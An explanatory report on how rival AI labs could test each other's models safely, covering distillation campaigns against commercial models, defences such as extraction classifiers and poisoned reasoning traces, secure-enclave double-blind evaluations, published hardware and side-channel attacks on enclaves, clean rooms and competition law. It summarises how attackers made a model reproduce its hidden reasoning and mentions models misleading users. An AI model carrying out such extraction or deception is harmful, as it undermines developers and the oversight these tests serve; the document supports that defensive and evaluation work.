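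Other American labs report the same problem. OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation, first seen in July, to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts to protect its newest models. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

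These labs used false identities, whereas an invited tester uses an account in its own name and has signed a contract. If the tester and the developer are also subject to the same country's courts, the tester has more to lose from being caught copying the model. But its test may be hard to distinguish from a distillation campaign by size. A test with 5,000 questions and ten attempts at each would produce 50,000 exchanges, a third of DeepSeek's total in February. The answers would also be useful beyond safety work. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model picks up general reasoning, which improves its performance even on subjects that the copied exchanges barely cover.

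A joint safety test adds little to this risk if the model is already on sale and the tester sees only the outputs that customers see. A rival can already query such a model through somebody else's account or buy records of other people's conversations with it, as Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime did. The added risk is much greater if the test covers an unreleased model, or if the tester sees reasoning that the developer hides from customers. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public.

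### How well do the defences work?

Developers try to recognise distillation from its pattern. A single request for careful data analysis is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of linked accounts are a strong sign of distillation. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to separate suspicious requests from harmless ones, and compares details such as internet addresses. In February it said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. These methods raise the chance of proving misuse, which is *p* in the earlier inequality.

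Identifying the lab behind a campaign is still easier than proving its involvement publicly. OpenAI linked part of the operation it disrupted to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence. Bans also work only briefly. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

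A second defence is to make each answer less useful for training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning traces teach a student model more than the answers alone. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on either exact traces or summaries, and the ones trained on exact traces did better. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show users summaries and protect the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek nonetheless found a way to make Claude reproduce the full text and built pipelines to collect it.

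The defences have improved quickly since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described several layers of protection, from extra training to account bans. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports a test with six attacking models. The success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for earlier requests and from 22.9% to 0.9% for the current request. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%.

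Those are large improvements, but a well-funded lab can keep trying. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Even at a success rate of 0.2%, that many requests would find about 24 working techniques. A 90% cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left 15 million, nearly as many as all three labs made in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. OpenAI's percentages also don't cover training on the final answers, which a developer has to release for anyone to use the model.

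More seriously, some defences interfere with joint safety tests. Hidden reasoning may contain the clearest evidence that a model is misleading its users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false alarms from the classifiers that detect extraction attempts at under 0.1%, or fewer than 50 in a test of 50,000 exchanges. But a tester trying to draw out a model's reasoning would probably set off many more, because its prompts would resemble an attack.

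A third kind of defence, altering the model's output, would do more damage to a safety test. The three American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) discuss a related approach, which poisons the reasoning traces so that a student model learns badly from them while the original model performs as well as before. The agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A safety tester who unknowingly received altered text would draw conclusions about something the model had not written. The developer could exempt the tester, but this defence would then not protect the model from distillation by the tester.

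Anthropic had a similar problem with its own customers. In June 2026 it apologised for putting invisible safeguards in its Fable 5 model and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Testers need at least that much notice, or they may attribute one model's answers to another.

### The developer sees the questions

API-only access does not protect the tester's private questions. The tester must send every question to the developer's servers in readable form, so a single run exposes the whole set. The tester can keep its scoring rules and reference answers private, but a developer that wants to train on the questions can write good answers itself.

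The distillation campaigns showed that the owner of an API can learn a lot from the requests it receives. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic could then read them. One batch, from an employee of a Chinese technology company, contained the full specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme. Anthropic also learned that Zhipu was turning public data on software flaws into hacking exercises, and learned which models Zhipu was using to solve and grade them. A tester would want to keep similar material private.

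The tester could ask the developer to promise not to read or keep the questions, but it would have no way to check that the developer kept the promise. It could also write new questions for every test, which protects future tests but takes a lot of expert work and makes it harder to compare results across models. A third option is to run the test in a secure enclave, which can keep the questions hidden from the developer's staff.

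With an ordinary API, the tester would like the developer to delete the log as soon as the test is over, but the developer wants to keep it as its best evidence in case the tester later trains a model on the answers.

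## How do secure enclaves protect a model and a test at once?

With an ordinary API, the developer can read every question the tester sends. If the tester instead runs the model on its own machines, it keeps its questions private but gets the weights. A secure enclave lets the two labs run the model and the test together on a machine that neither can look inside, a technique called confidential computing. This is a double-blind evaluation, because the developer cannot see the questions and the tester cannot see the weights.

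A developer's promise not to keep the test questions would not give the same protection, because even an honest developer might train on them by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. The paper is the technical report on a double-blind evaluation of a Google DeepMind model, and it explains how the enclave worked.

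### Keys and encrypted memory

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each enclave chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that the chip is genuine.

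Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key for it, uses the key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The machine's operator controls the operating system and could remove the memory modules, but would find only encrypted data in them. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it saves to disk.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the enclave has to cover these as well as the machine's central processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how machines with recent NVIDIA hardware encrypt traffic between the central processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

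### Checking the software before sending anything

Each lab has to know exactly which software the enclave is running before it uploads anything. Encrypted memory would not protect the developer's weights if that software sent them to the tester.

The enclave therefore measures its software as it starts up. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test, measures the next layer before handing over control. A common method is to fold each new layer into a running value:

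*m*(new) = *H*(*m*(old) ‖ *H*(next layer)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings together. Changing any layer changes every value after it, so the final value identifies the whole stack.

The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, called an attestation. A lab requesting one sends a random number that the enclave must include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The lab uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave rather than in another machine in the same building.

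A hash alone shows only that the software has not changed. To find out what the software does, the lab needs the source code and a reproducible build, which is a way of compiling code that produces an identical program every time. The lab can then compile the published code itself and compare hashes. It could also leave this to others, since one honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it would expose a substitution.

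Intel and AMD keep the source code of their enclaves' lowest layers secret, so every user has to trust the chip's manufacturer about those layers. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for all users of a chip, so an operator can't give one victim a special version. The code can still contain bugs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, explains that attestation can prove which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct.

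Each lab releases its secrets only after these checks succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could do this with its weights. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server. The enclave sends its attestation to that server, which checks it against a list of approved software. If it matches, the server sends back the key, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

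The developer should run the key server. Anyone who can edit the server's rules can add their own software to the approved list and decrypt the weights, so letting the host run it would bring back the risk the enclave was meant to remove. The developer also has to take retired enclave software off the list promptly. Otherwise a thief could start an old version with a known flaw, let it receive the key, and break into it.

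### Two millionaires and one program

The measures described so far protect a customer from the company that operates the machine, but not from a second customer, who may have written the program that handles the first customer's data. An enclave will run even a program that copies the test questions and sends them to the developer.

Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts a balance from each, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the code, check that the attested hash matches it, and upload their balances. If one of them had added a line that printed the other's balance, the hash would not have matched and the other would not have uploaded it.

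The program also has to limit how many times it runs. If one millionaire could repeat the comparison with invented balances, they could find the other's balance to the nearest dollar in about 30 tries, provided it was below $1 billion.

Two labs could use the same method if they were willing to show each other all their code. But the developer's inference code, which runs the model, may contain valuable tricks for making it faster, and the tester's scoring code may reveal what the tester considers a dangerous answer. If one lab hides its code, the other lab cannot tell whether that code leaks data.

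### Approving code that one side cannot read

Trask and colleagues address this by limiting what hidden code can do. Any program can be broken down into smaller functions until they are too basic to be secret. A developer's inference code may combine these functions in an original way, but the functions themselves add or multiply tables of numbers and come from public libraries such as PyTorch. Adding two tables of numbers cannot send anything over a network.

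The developer can black out the sensitive parts of its code and prove that those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester can read the rest, and can black out parts of its own code on the same terms. The developer's hidden code could still leak test questions through any results the developer receives, so the tester would want to limit those results. A single percentage score with two decimal places can carry only about 13 bits, less than two characters of text.

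PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinates this process. The labs can first exchange mock versions of the model and the test, with the right format but invented contents, and use these to write their code. Each lab then uploads its real assets and reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. They also agree in advance on who will receive the results.

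This approval works much like the committee in the joint venture between SICPA and Flex, where both partners had to agree to every task. PySyft gives each lab a similar veto without a jointly owned company. Nothing runs if the labs disagree about what to run, because the software cannot settle the disagreement.

### The 2024 rehearsal and the 2026 pilot

OpenMined first tried the method across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the experiment. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

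With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation. The outside researcher could also see the model's full structure. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a frontier lab would object to it.

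*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had used real secrets in an evaluation that year. The company supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, with one H100 GPU and an Intel processor that uses TDX, Intel's enclave technology.

Two organisations tested the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind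 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* stresses that both sides now had something real to protect, unlike in 2024.

The pilot shows that a large company's security and legal staff will let a proprietary model into such a system. It is weaker evidence about rival labs, because neither tester sells a competing model, so neither had an obvious commercial reason to steal Gemini's weights. AVERI also decrypted the model's answers so that its staff could judge them. A rival could have saved those answers to train its own model, as it could with answers from an API.

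### How much slower is a model in an enclave?

Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5%, but they did not measure it in the pilot. The figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article about its own H100 GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, have since measured the slowdown on a newer machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran the same models on the same hardware with the protection switched on and off. With suitable settings, an open model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Unsuitable settings, including some defaults in popular software, increased the slowdown to between 30% and 40%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%, entirely because the machine has to encrypt the data the GPUs exchange.

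Even the worst of these figures would be tolerable for a safety test. A 40% drop in speed turns a three-day run into a five-day one, and the labs would probably spend far longer agreeing to the test.

The penalty can be much larger without a GPU that supports enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that uses only the CPU. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compressed to fit the available memory.

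| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 100 times slower than the GPU, but nearly all of the slowdown came from using the central processor. The enclave itself reduced speed by 10%. It also doubled the price, because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same number of free cores. Compression may have changed the results too. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU.

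Schnabl and colleagues also address the risk that a developer could load a version of its model made to behave well on the test and sell a different one, which a tester who cannot see the weights would miss. In their design, the enclave computes a hash of the weights and records it in a public log, together with a hash of the test and the score. If the developer later runs its commercial service in an enclave too, customers can check that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested model. A rival lab could use the same check to confirm that it had tested the right model.

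### Whom did the testers have to trust in 2026?

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but in the 2026 pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google supplied the enclave's operating system too, and although its source code is public, outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because these require private signing keys. The team decided that rewriting Gemini's inference code with only open-source functions would take too much engineering work, so some proprietary code ran without inspection and without the restriction to approved functions, which AVERI knew and accepted.

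The arrangement protected the weights well, since they never left Google's infrastructure. AVERI's prompts were less protected, because AVERI relied considerably on Google to keep them secret from Google. This was still better than an ordinary API, because Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see the prompts, for example by hiding something in the uninspected code, and an accidental leak into its training data was much less likely. That might reasonably be enough for a non-profit worried mainly about accidents, but probably not for a rival lab that suspects the developer of wanting its tests.

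### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have also broken into enclaves without help from the manufacturer. In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device the group built for under $1,000 that attaches to a server's memory and records the traffic between the memory and the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

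The recorded data is encrypted, but current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the encrypted data still contains patterns. The researchers used these patterns to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel processor, which let them sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check for protected GPUs while running programs outside any enclave. A related method recovered secret keys from an enclave on one of AMD's latest server chips.

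Neither manufacturer promised a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A software update could not solve the problem because the flaw is in the part of the processor that encrypts memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, a real fix requires new hardware.

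AMD does sometimes address attacks that it considers out of scope. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates that AMD released in December 2025 against a different physical attack.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. The manufacturers intend them only to protect a customer from a cloud company's software and staff, assuming the company's buildings are reasonably secure. Rival labs that put an enclave in one lab's building would be closer to the situation that worries Schneier.

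Other attacks need only control of the host's software. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious host can reconstruct the prompts people send to a language model inside an Intel enclave. Before the model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The host cannot read the table, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokenizer uses, and these reveal the words. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on preventing such leaks, reports that the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several families of models. Protecting the GPU does not prevent this attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

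This attack is especially relevant to double-blind tests because the tester wants to hide the prompts, and the 2026 pilot used the same Intel technology. A developer that hosted the enclave would find the attack easier because it would know its own tokenizer.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack if its developers follow Intel's security advice. Hornetz and colleagues agree that this works in the short term. They built a tokenizer that uses memory the same way for any text, and found the slowdown acceptable. Labs planning a double-blind test should therefore check that the approved code includes such a tokenizer.

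AMD's enclaves have had similar trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a software attack called Fabricked let a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation, and that the attack worked every time. AMD does repair flaws that a malicious host could exploit, and its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces a fix for another one.

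Updates protect a lab only if it can tell whether the host has installed them. Attestation normally shows this because the chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so a lab can refuse to send its data to an outdated machine. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind that key from an older AMD server chip. Anyone with the secret could sign a report falsely showing that the machine was up to date.

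### Who should host the machine?

In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that either partner could host the enclave, because the hardware removed the need to trust the host. The TEE.fail attack makes that hard to accept, and Chuang and colleagues now tell enclave users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

If the tester hosts the enclave, the developer's weights, perhaps the most valuable thing it owns, are on a machine in a rival's building. The rival could attack the machine in private with cheap equipment, and if the attack worked, the developer might never find out. In the worked example with weights worth $100 million, an enclave could replace equity only if it cut the tester's chance of taking the weights from 0.8 to below 0.48. An enclave on the tester's premises might not achieve even that reduction against a determined lab with good engineers.

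If the developer hosts the test, the weights stay with the developer, but the questions could leak. This is the better choice if the labs can't find anyone else to host, because the tester can write new questions after a leak, while the developer can't take back leaked weights. However, the tester gets less protection than the term "double-blind" suggests.

A data centre that belongs to neither lab would be better still. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, assuming that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business by tampering with its own machines than it could gain. The same inequality applies to joint ventures, except that here the cloud company's other customers take the place of the shared company. The deterrent depends on somebody discovering the tampering, but a cloud company also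 has much less use for a stolen safety test than a rival lab would.

The labs would still have to verify that the machine was in that data centre. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip but not the location, so a dishonest operator could run the enclave somewhere else and still produce a valid report. Rezabek and colleagues add a second signed report from a security chip that the cloud company has certified, and link the two reports to show that they come from the same physical machine. They built a working version on Google Cloud. Some other enclave users have started listing the individual processors they know to be in secure places and refusing all others.

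Finding a neutral cloud company may be harder than verifying its address. Google develops its own frontier models, Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so none of the three would be obviously neutral in a test between OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies do sometimes accept a host that isn't neutral. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it would run part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing its customers' AI requests privately, although Google and Apple compete in smartphones.

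NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that whoever hosts an enclave can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine, and that confidential computing does not protect against this. A developer hosting the enclave could therefore stop a test it expected its model to fail. But the tester would notice at once, so an ordinary contract with a penalty for interrupting the test should deal with the problem fairly well.

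### Models that need many machines

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such GPUs just to store them. The machine that Asad and Grunseid tested could hold that model, because its eight B200 GPUs have about 1,460 GB of usable memory in total. A model five times larger would need four such machines.

Labs have much less evidence about enclaves that span several machines. Every machine has to pass attestation, and every connection between them needs encryption. Asad and Grunseid explain why this traffic is harder to protect efficiently, but they did not measure the loss of efficiency. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model, even if nobody can read the messages. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next steps are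 larger clusters and software that hides a model's structure from the tester.

### Lawyers and code reviewers

The technical report on the 2026 pilot concludes that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle to double-blind tests. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort. An early sign of this came in 2024, when preparation and approval took 27 minutes even with public data, a toy test and everyone on the same call.

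Labs that use an enclave still need a contract. They have to agree on who pays for the machine, who receives the results, what the tester may publish and what happens if someone switches the enclave off. But the enclave can spare them the hardest clauses, which cover how to prove misuse of the weights or test questions, because neither side sees the other's material.

Some of the work should become easier with repetition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose enclave program that can load many different models, so that the partners can review it once and seldom change it. Trask and colleagues hope for a standard check as simple as the padlock symbol in a web browser. Each lab's own parts will still change, and a new version of the model may come with new inference code that the tester has to approve.

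Code review can also leak information between rival labs, because an engineer who reads the visible parts of a competitor's inference code may learn from it, and the enclave cannot control what that engineer remembers. Blacking out more code reduces what the other lab can learn, but makes both labs more dependent on the list of approved functions being right. NVIDIA suggests that partners need not read all of each other's code and can instead agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules, with an outside auditor where the stakes are high. Rival labs would then need an auditor whom both trust with their source code.

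## What can clean rooms keep apart?

Lawyers had to deal with people remembering a rival's secrets long before enclaves existed. They usually use a clean room, which separates people or data so that protected information does not pass between firms. Software companies, merging firms, advertisers and courts each have their own version, and some do not protect the owner of the information.

### Rebuilding a product without seeing it

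In 1984, Phoenix Technologies set out to write a substitute for IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a personal computer. IBM had printed the code in a manual but held the copyright, so Phoenix needed to show that it had not copied anything. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a description of what it did. Programmers who had never read IBM's code then wrote a new program from the description alone. Phoenix sold the result to makers of IBM-compatible computers.

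In clean-room engineering, one group studies an existing product and describes what it does, and a second group builds a new product from that description. Only the description may pass between the groups, and the company's own lawyers check it for copied material. If the original product's owner suspects copying, they can compare the two products and ask a court for the records of what the groups told each other.

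The barrier protected Phoenix from a lawsuit, but IBM faced competition anyway because copyright covers the text of a program, not what the program does. A lab could put the same barrier between its developers and its researchers who had studied a rival's model, but a one-page description of the rival's training method might be all the developers needed. A confidentiality agreement would have to forbid sharing that description too. The record-keeping is still worth copying, because a lab accused of stealing a design could use its records to show when its own engineers had the idea. A court would probably be suspicious of a lab that had promised to keep records and couldn't produce them.

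### Clean teams in mergers

Two competitors planning a merger need to see each other's prices, costs and plans, but they will still be competitors if the deal falls through. They often give the information to a clean team, a small group that keeps it from the rest of the business. In guidance from 2018, the US Federal Trade Commission advises companies to exclude from the team anyone responsible for pricing, competitive planning or strategy, and to have outside lawyers vet every member.

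The team reads the documents in a data room that should not let anyone download or email them. Its reports to colleagues should contain only combined, anonymous figures, and a lawyer should review each report before colleagues see it. When the talks end, the members destroy the files and preferably their own analyses.

When two companies plan to merge, their lawyers look for breaches, and FTC staff reviewing the merger may find one in the companies' documents. In one review, the staff found that the chief executives of two merging hair-transplant companies had repeatedly told each other about future products, price floors and discounts. The FTC did not challenge the merger but brought a case over the exchange. No agency routinely reads the documents of two labs that are only testing each other's models, so a breach there could easily stay hidden.

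Clean teams also work better for price information than for research. An accountant who has seen a competitor's price list can return to a job that doesn't involve setting prices, but an AI researcher who has seen a rival's training method would find it useful in almost any research job.

### Software that answers only approved questions

A data clean room is a cloud service that lets two companies analyse their data together under rules about what each may ask and take away. A newspaper and a grocery store could use one to see whether an advertisement had led subscribers to buy something, without exchanging customer lists. *What Are "Data Clean Rooms"?* (Keegan, 2023) describes the usual settings, which restrict the types of query, the level of detail, the users and the duration, and can add random noise to the results. If one lab tests another's model, the two could use a clean room to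 check whether the developer's training data contained the tester's private questions.

The rules have to be strict because answers that look harmless can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the tester is allowed to ask how many words of training data came from any group of at least 50 websites. The tester asks about 51 sites, then about the same group without one of them, and the difference shows exactly how many words came from that site. If the software added a random error of about a million words to each answer, the difference would be off by about 1.4 million. But repeating both queries 100 times and averaging the results would reduce the error to about 140,000 words, so the labs would also have to limit the number of queries.

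In November 2024, FTC staff warned that most data clean rooms do not protect privacy by default. Many services initially give both companies full access to all the data, and each restriction has to be configured. The service is also another place data can leak from. If it does not require two-factor authentication, a thief who tricks a user into revealing a password could expose millions of people's records.

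Each company can check the service's log to see what the other asked. But if a careless setting allowed a harmful query, the log will list it as permitted. An enclave can prove which rules the software is enforcing, but the labs still have to choose good rules.

### A locked room on the owner's premises

In American patent cases, one company's experts sometimes need to read a competitor's source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for this. The owner puts the code on a computer without internet access in a secured room, and the visitors may not copy it to any device. They can request paper copies of limited portions they need for the case. The order can also bar people who have read the code from helping to obtain patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

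A developer could set up a similar room for visiting safety researchers. The visitors would work on the developer's computers, with access to the weights and internal activations, and take away only notes and results that its staff had approved. Supervisors, cameras and computer logs would have a good chance of catching someone who photographed a screen, but would not reveal what the visitors told a colleague a month later.

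### Three researchers go home

Suppose the tester sends three researchers to such a room for two months. They can retrain the model, examine its activations and talk to the people who built it. No files leave the room, but the researchers learn the developer's ideas. Even knowing that an idea failed could save a competitor months of work, and that knowledge leaves no trace in the competitor's products.

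One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the three may not help to build their own lab's models. It relies on secrets going out of date. In the earlier worked example, the ideas were worth $60 million, and equity was only just worth its cost of $12 million once an enclave protected the weights. Suppose the room protects the weights equally well and the ideas lose half their value every four months, which is a guess. In millions of dollars, the results are:

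| Cooling-off period | Value of the ideas afterwards | Expected loss on the ideas | Equity saves, on ideas and weights | Gain from equity after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 21 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 months | 35.7 | 12.5 | 8.7 | −3.3 |
| 6 months | 21.2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | −5.8 |
| 12 months | 7.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | −8.2 |

A three-month cooling-off period would be enough to replace equity here. Six months would be enough even if the researchers ignored the restriction half the time, since equity would then save about 9.6. But if the ideas took four years to lose half their value, equity would still be worth buying alongside a six-month period, though only just. Cooling-off periods therefore work well for details of the current model but badly for lasting research methods.

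This protection would reduce the tester's own development work. After the three researchers had spent two months in the room, six months of cooling-off would take 18 person-months out of that work in return for 6 person-months of study. They could do other safety research in the meantime, but much of that research also helps to make models more capable, so the labs would have to agree on what counts as safety research. Good researchers may also refuse to volunteer if it holds back their careers. And since Californian law voids almost all agreements not to compete, one of the three could resign and join a third lab, bound only by the duty of confidentiality.

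The tester could instead keep the three apart from its own developers permanently, or send consultants who work for neither lab. Either option protects the developer for longer but keeps the safety findings from the people who need them. If the visitors discover that a training method makes models deceptive, any useful warning to the tester's developers will disclose something about the method. A lawyer can review the warning, as with a clean team's report, but may not recognise a technical secret. And if the labs want the visitors to bring new skills home, separation prevents that.

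The developer will also want to read any paper before the researchers publish it. It may have a fair reason to remove the model's size, but it will be tempted to remove embarrassing results too. The contract could give it 30 days to delete technical details on an agreed list, forbid other deletions, and have an outside referee settle disputes. Even fair deletions may prevent other scientists from repeating the experiment.

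### When is it illegal to share?

Labs also need barriers to stay within competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how it might apply to AI labs. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

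Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably pass that test. The risk is greater if the labs exchange release dates or pricing plans, or if a rival can infer such information from an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced this risk in 2025 by testing each other's public models.

According to the European Union's June 2026 note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy*, competitors can break EU law by sharing commercially sensitive information, even if they make no agreement. Sensitive information includes prices, capacity, production and strategy, but usually not technical issues relevant to the whole industry. Labs could probably share a general method for detecting deception safely, but not their computing capacity or launch plans.

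A firm that receives sensitive information and stays in the market is presumed to use it. To rebut the presumption, the firm must publicly distance itself from the exchange or report it to the authorities. The presumption is realistic, but it gives little help to a developer who suspects theft, because the developer may itself have broken the law by disclosing the information. Passing the information through an intermediary does not avoid the problem, and the intermediary may also be liable. A neutral auditor who reviewed both labs' code would have to be careful about what it told each lab.

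Clean teams reduce these risks by keeping the information from people who make commercial decisions. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that the European Commission's 2023 guidelines endorse clean teams and independent trustees for any cooperation between competitors, not just mergers. Van Bael & Bellis (2023), another law firm, regrets how brief the guidance is. Two labs setting up a secure room would still have to work out most of the rules themselves.

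### Would a joint venture be safer?

Competition law still applies to labs that own a venture jointly. They may have to exchange sensitive information just to negotiate the venture, so the FTC's 2018 advice on sharing information covers joint ventures as well as mergers. A large enough venture may also need merger review in the United States. The EU's merger rules can apply if the venture will operate as a lasting, independent business, while a research unit that serves only its parent labs usually falls under the EU's rules on agreements between companies. Once the venture is running, a board with members from both labs could pass each lab's commercial plans to the other, so the venture would need its own clean team.

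In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and partners that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act calls these projects joint ventures, but the partners need only a contract, not a jointly owned company. It does not cover exchanges of prices, costs or marketing plans that the research does not reasonably require. Felstead concludes that jointly designing and running safety tests would probably qualify. A lab could therefore get this protection by signing a contract and using a secure room.

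### Does safety work need an exemption?

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree to develop AI more slowly.

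The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. A joint safety test leaves each lab free to release what it likes, but an agreement to slow down could count as a restriction on output, which courts usually condemn outright. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) covers a suit over an alleged slowdown. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption.

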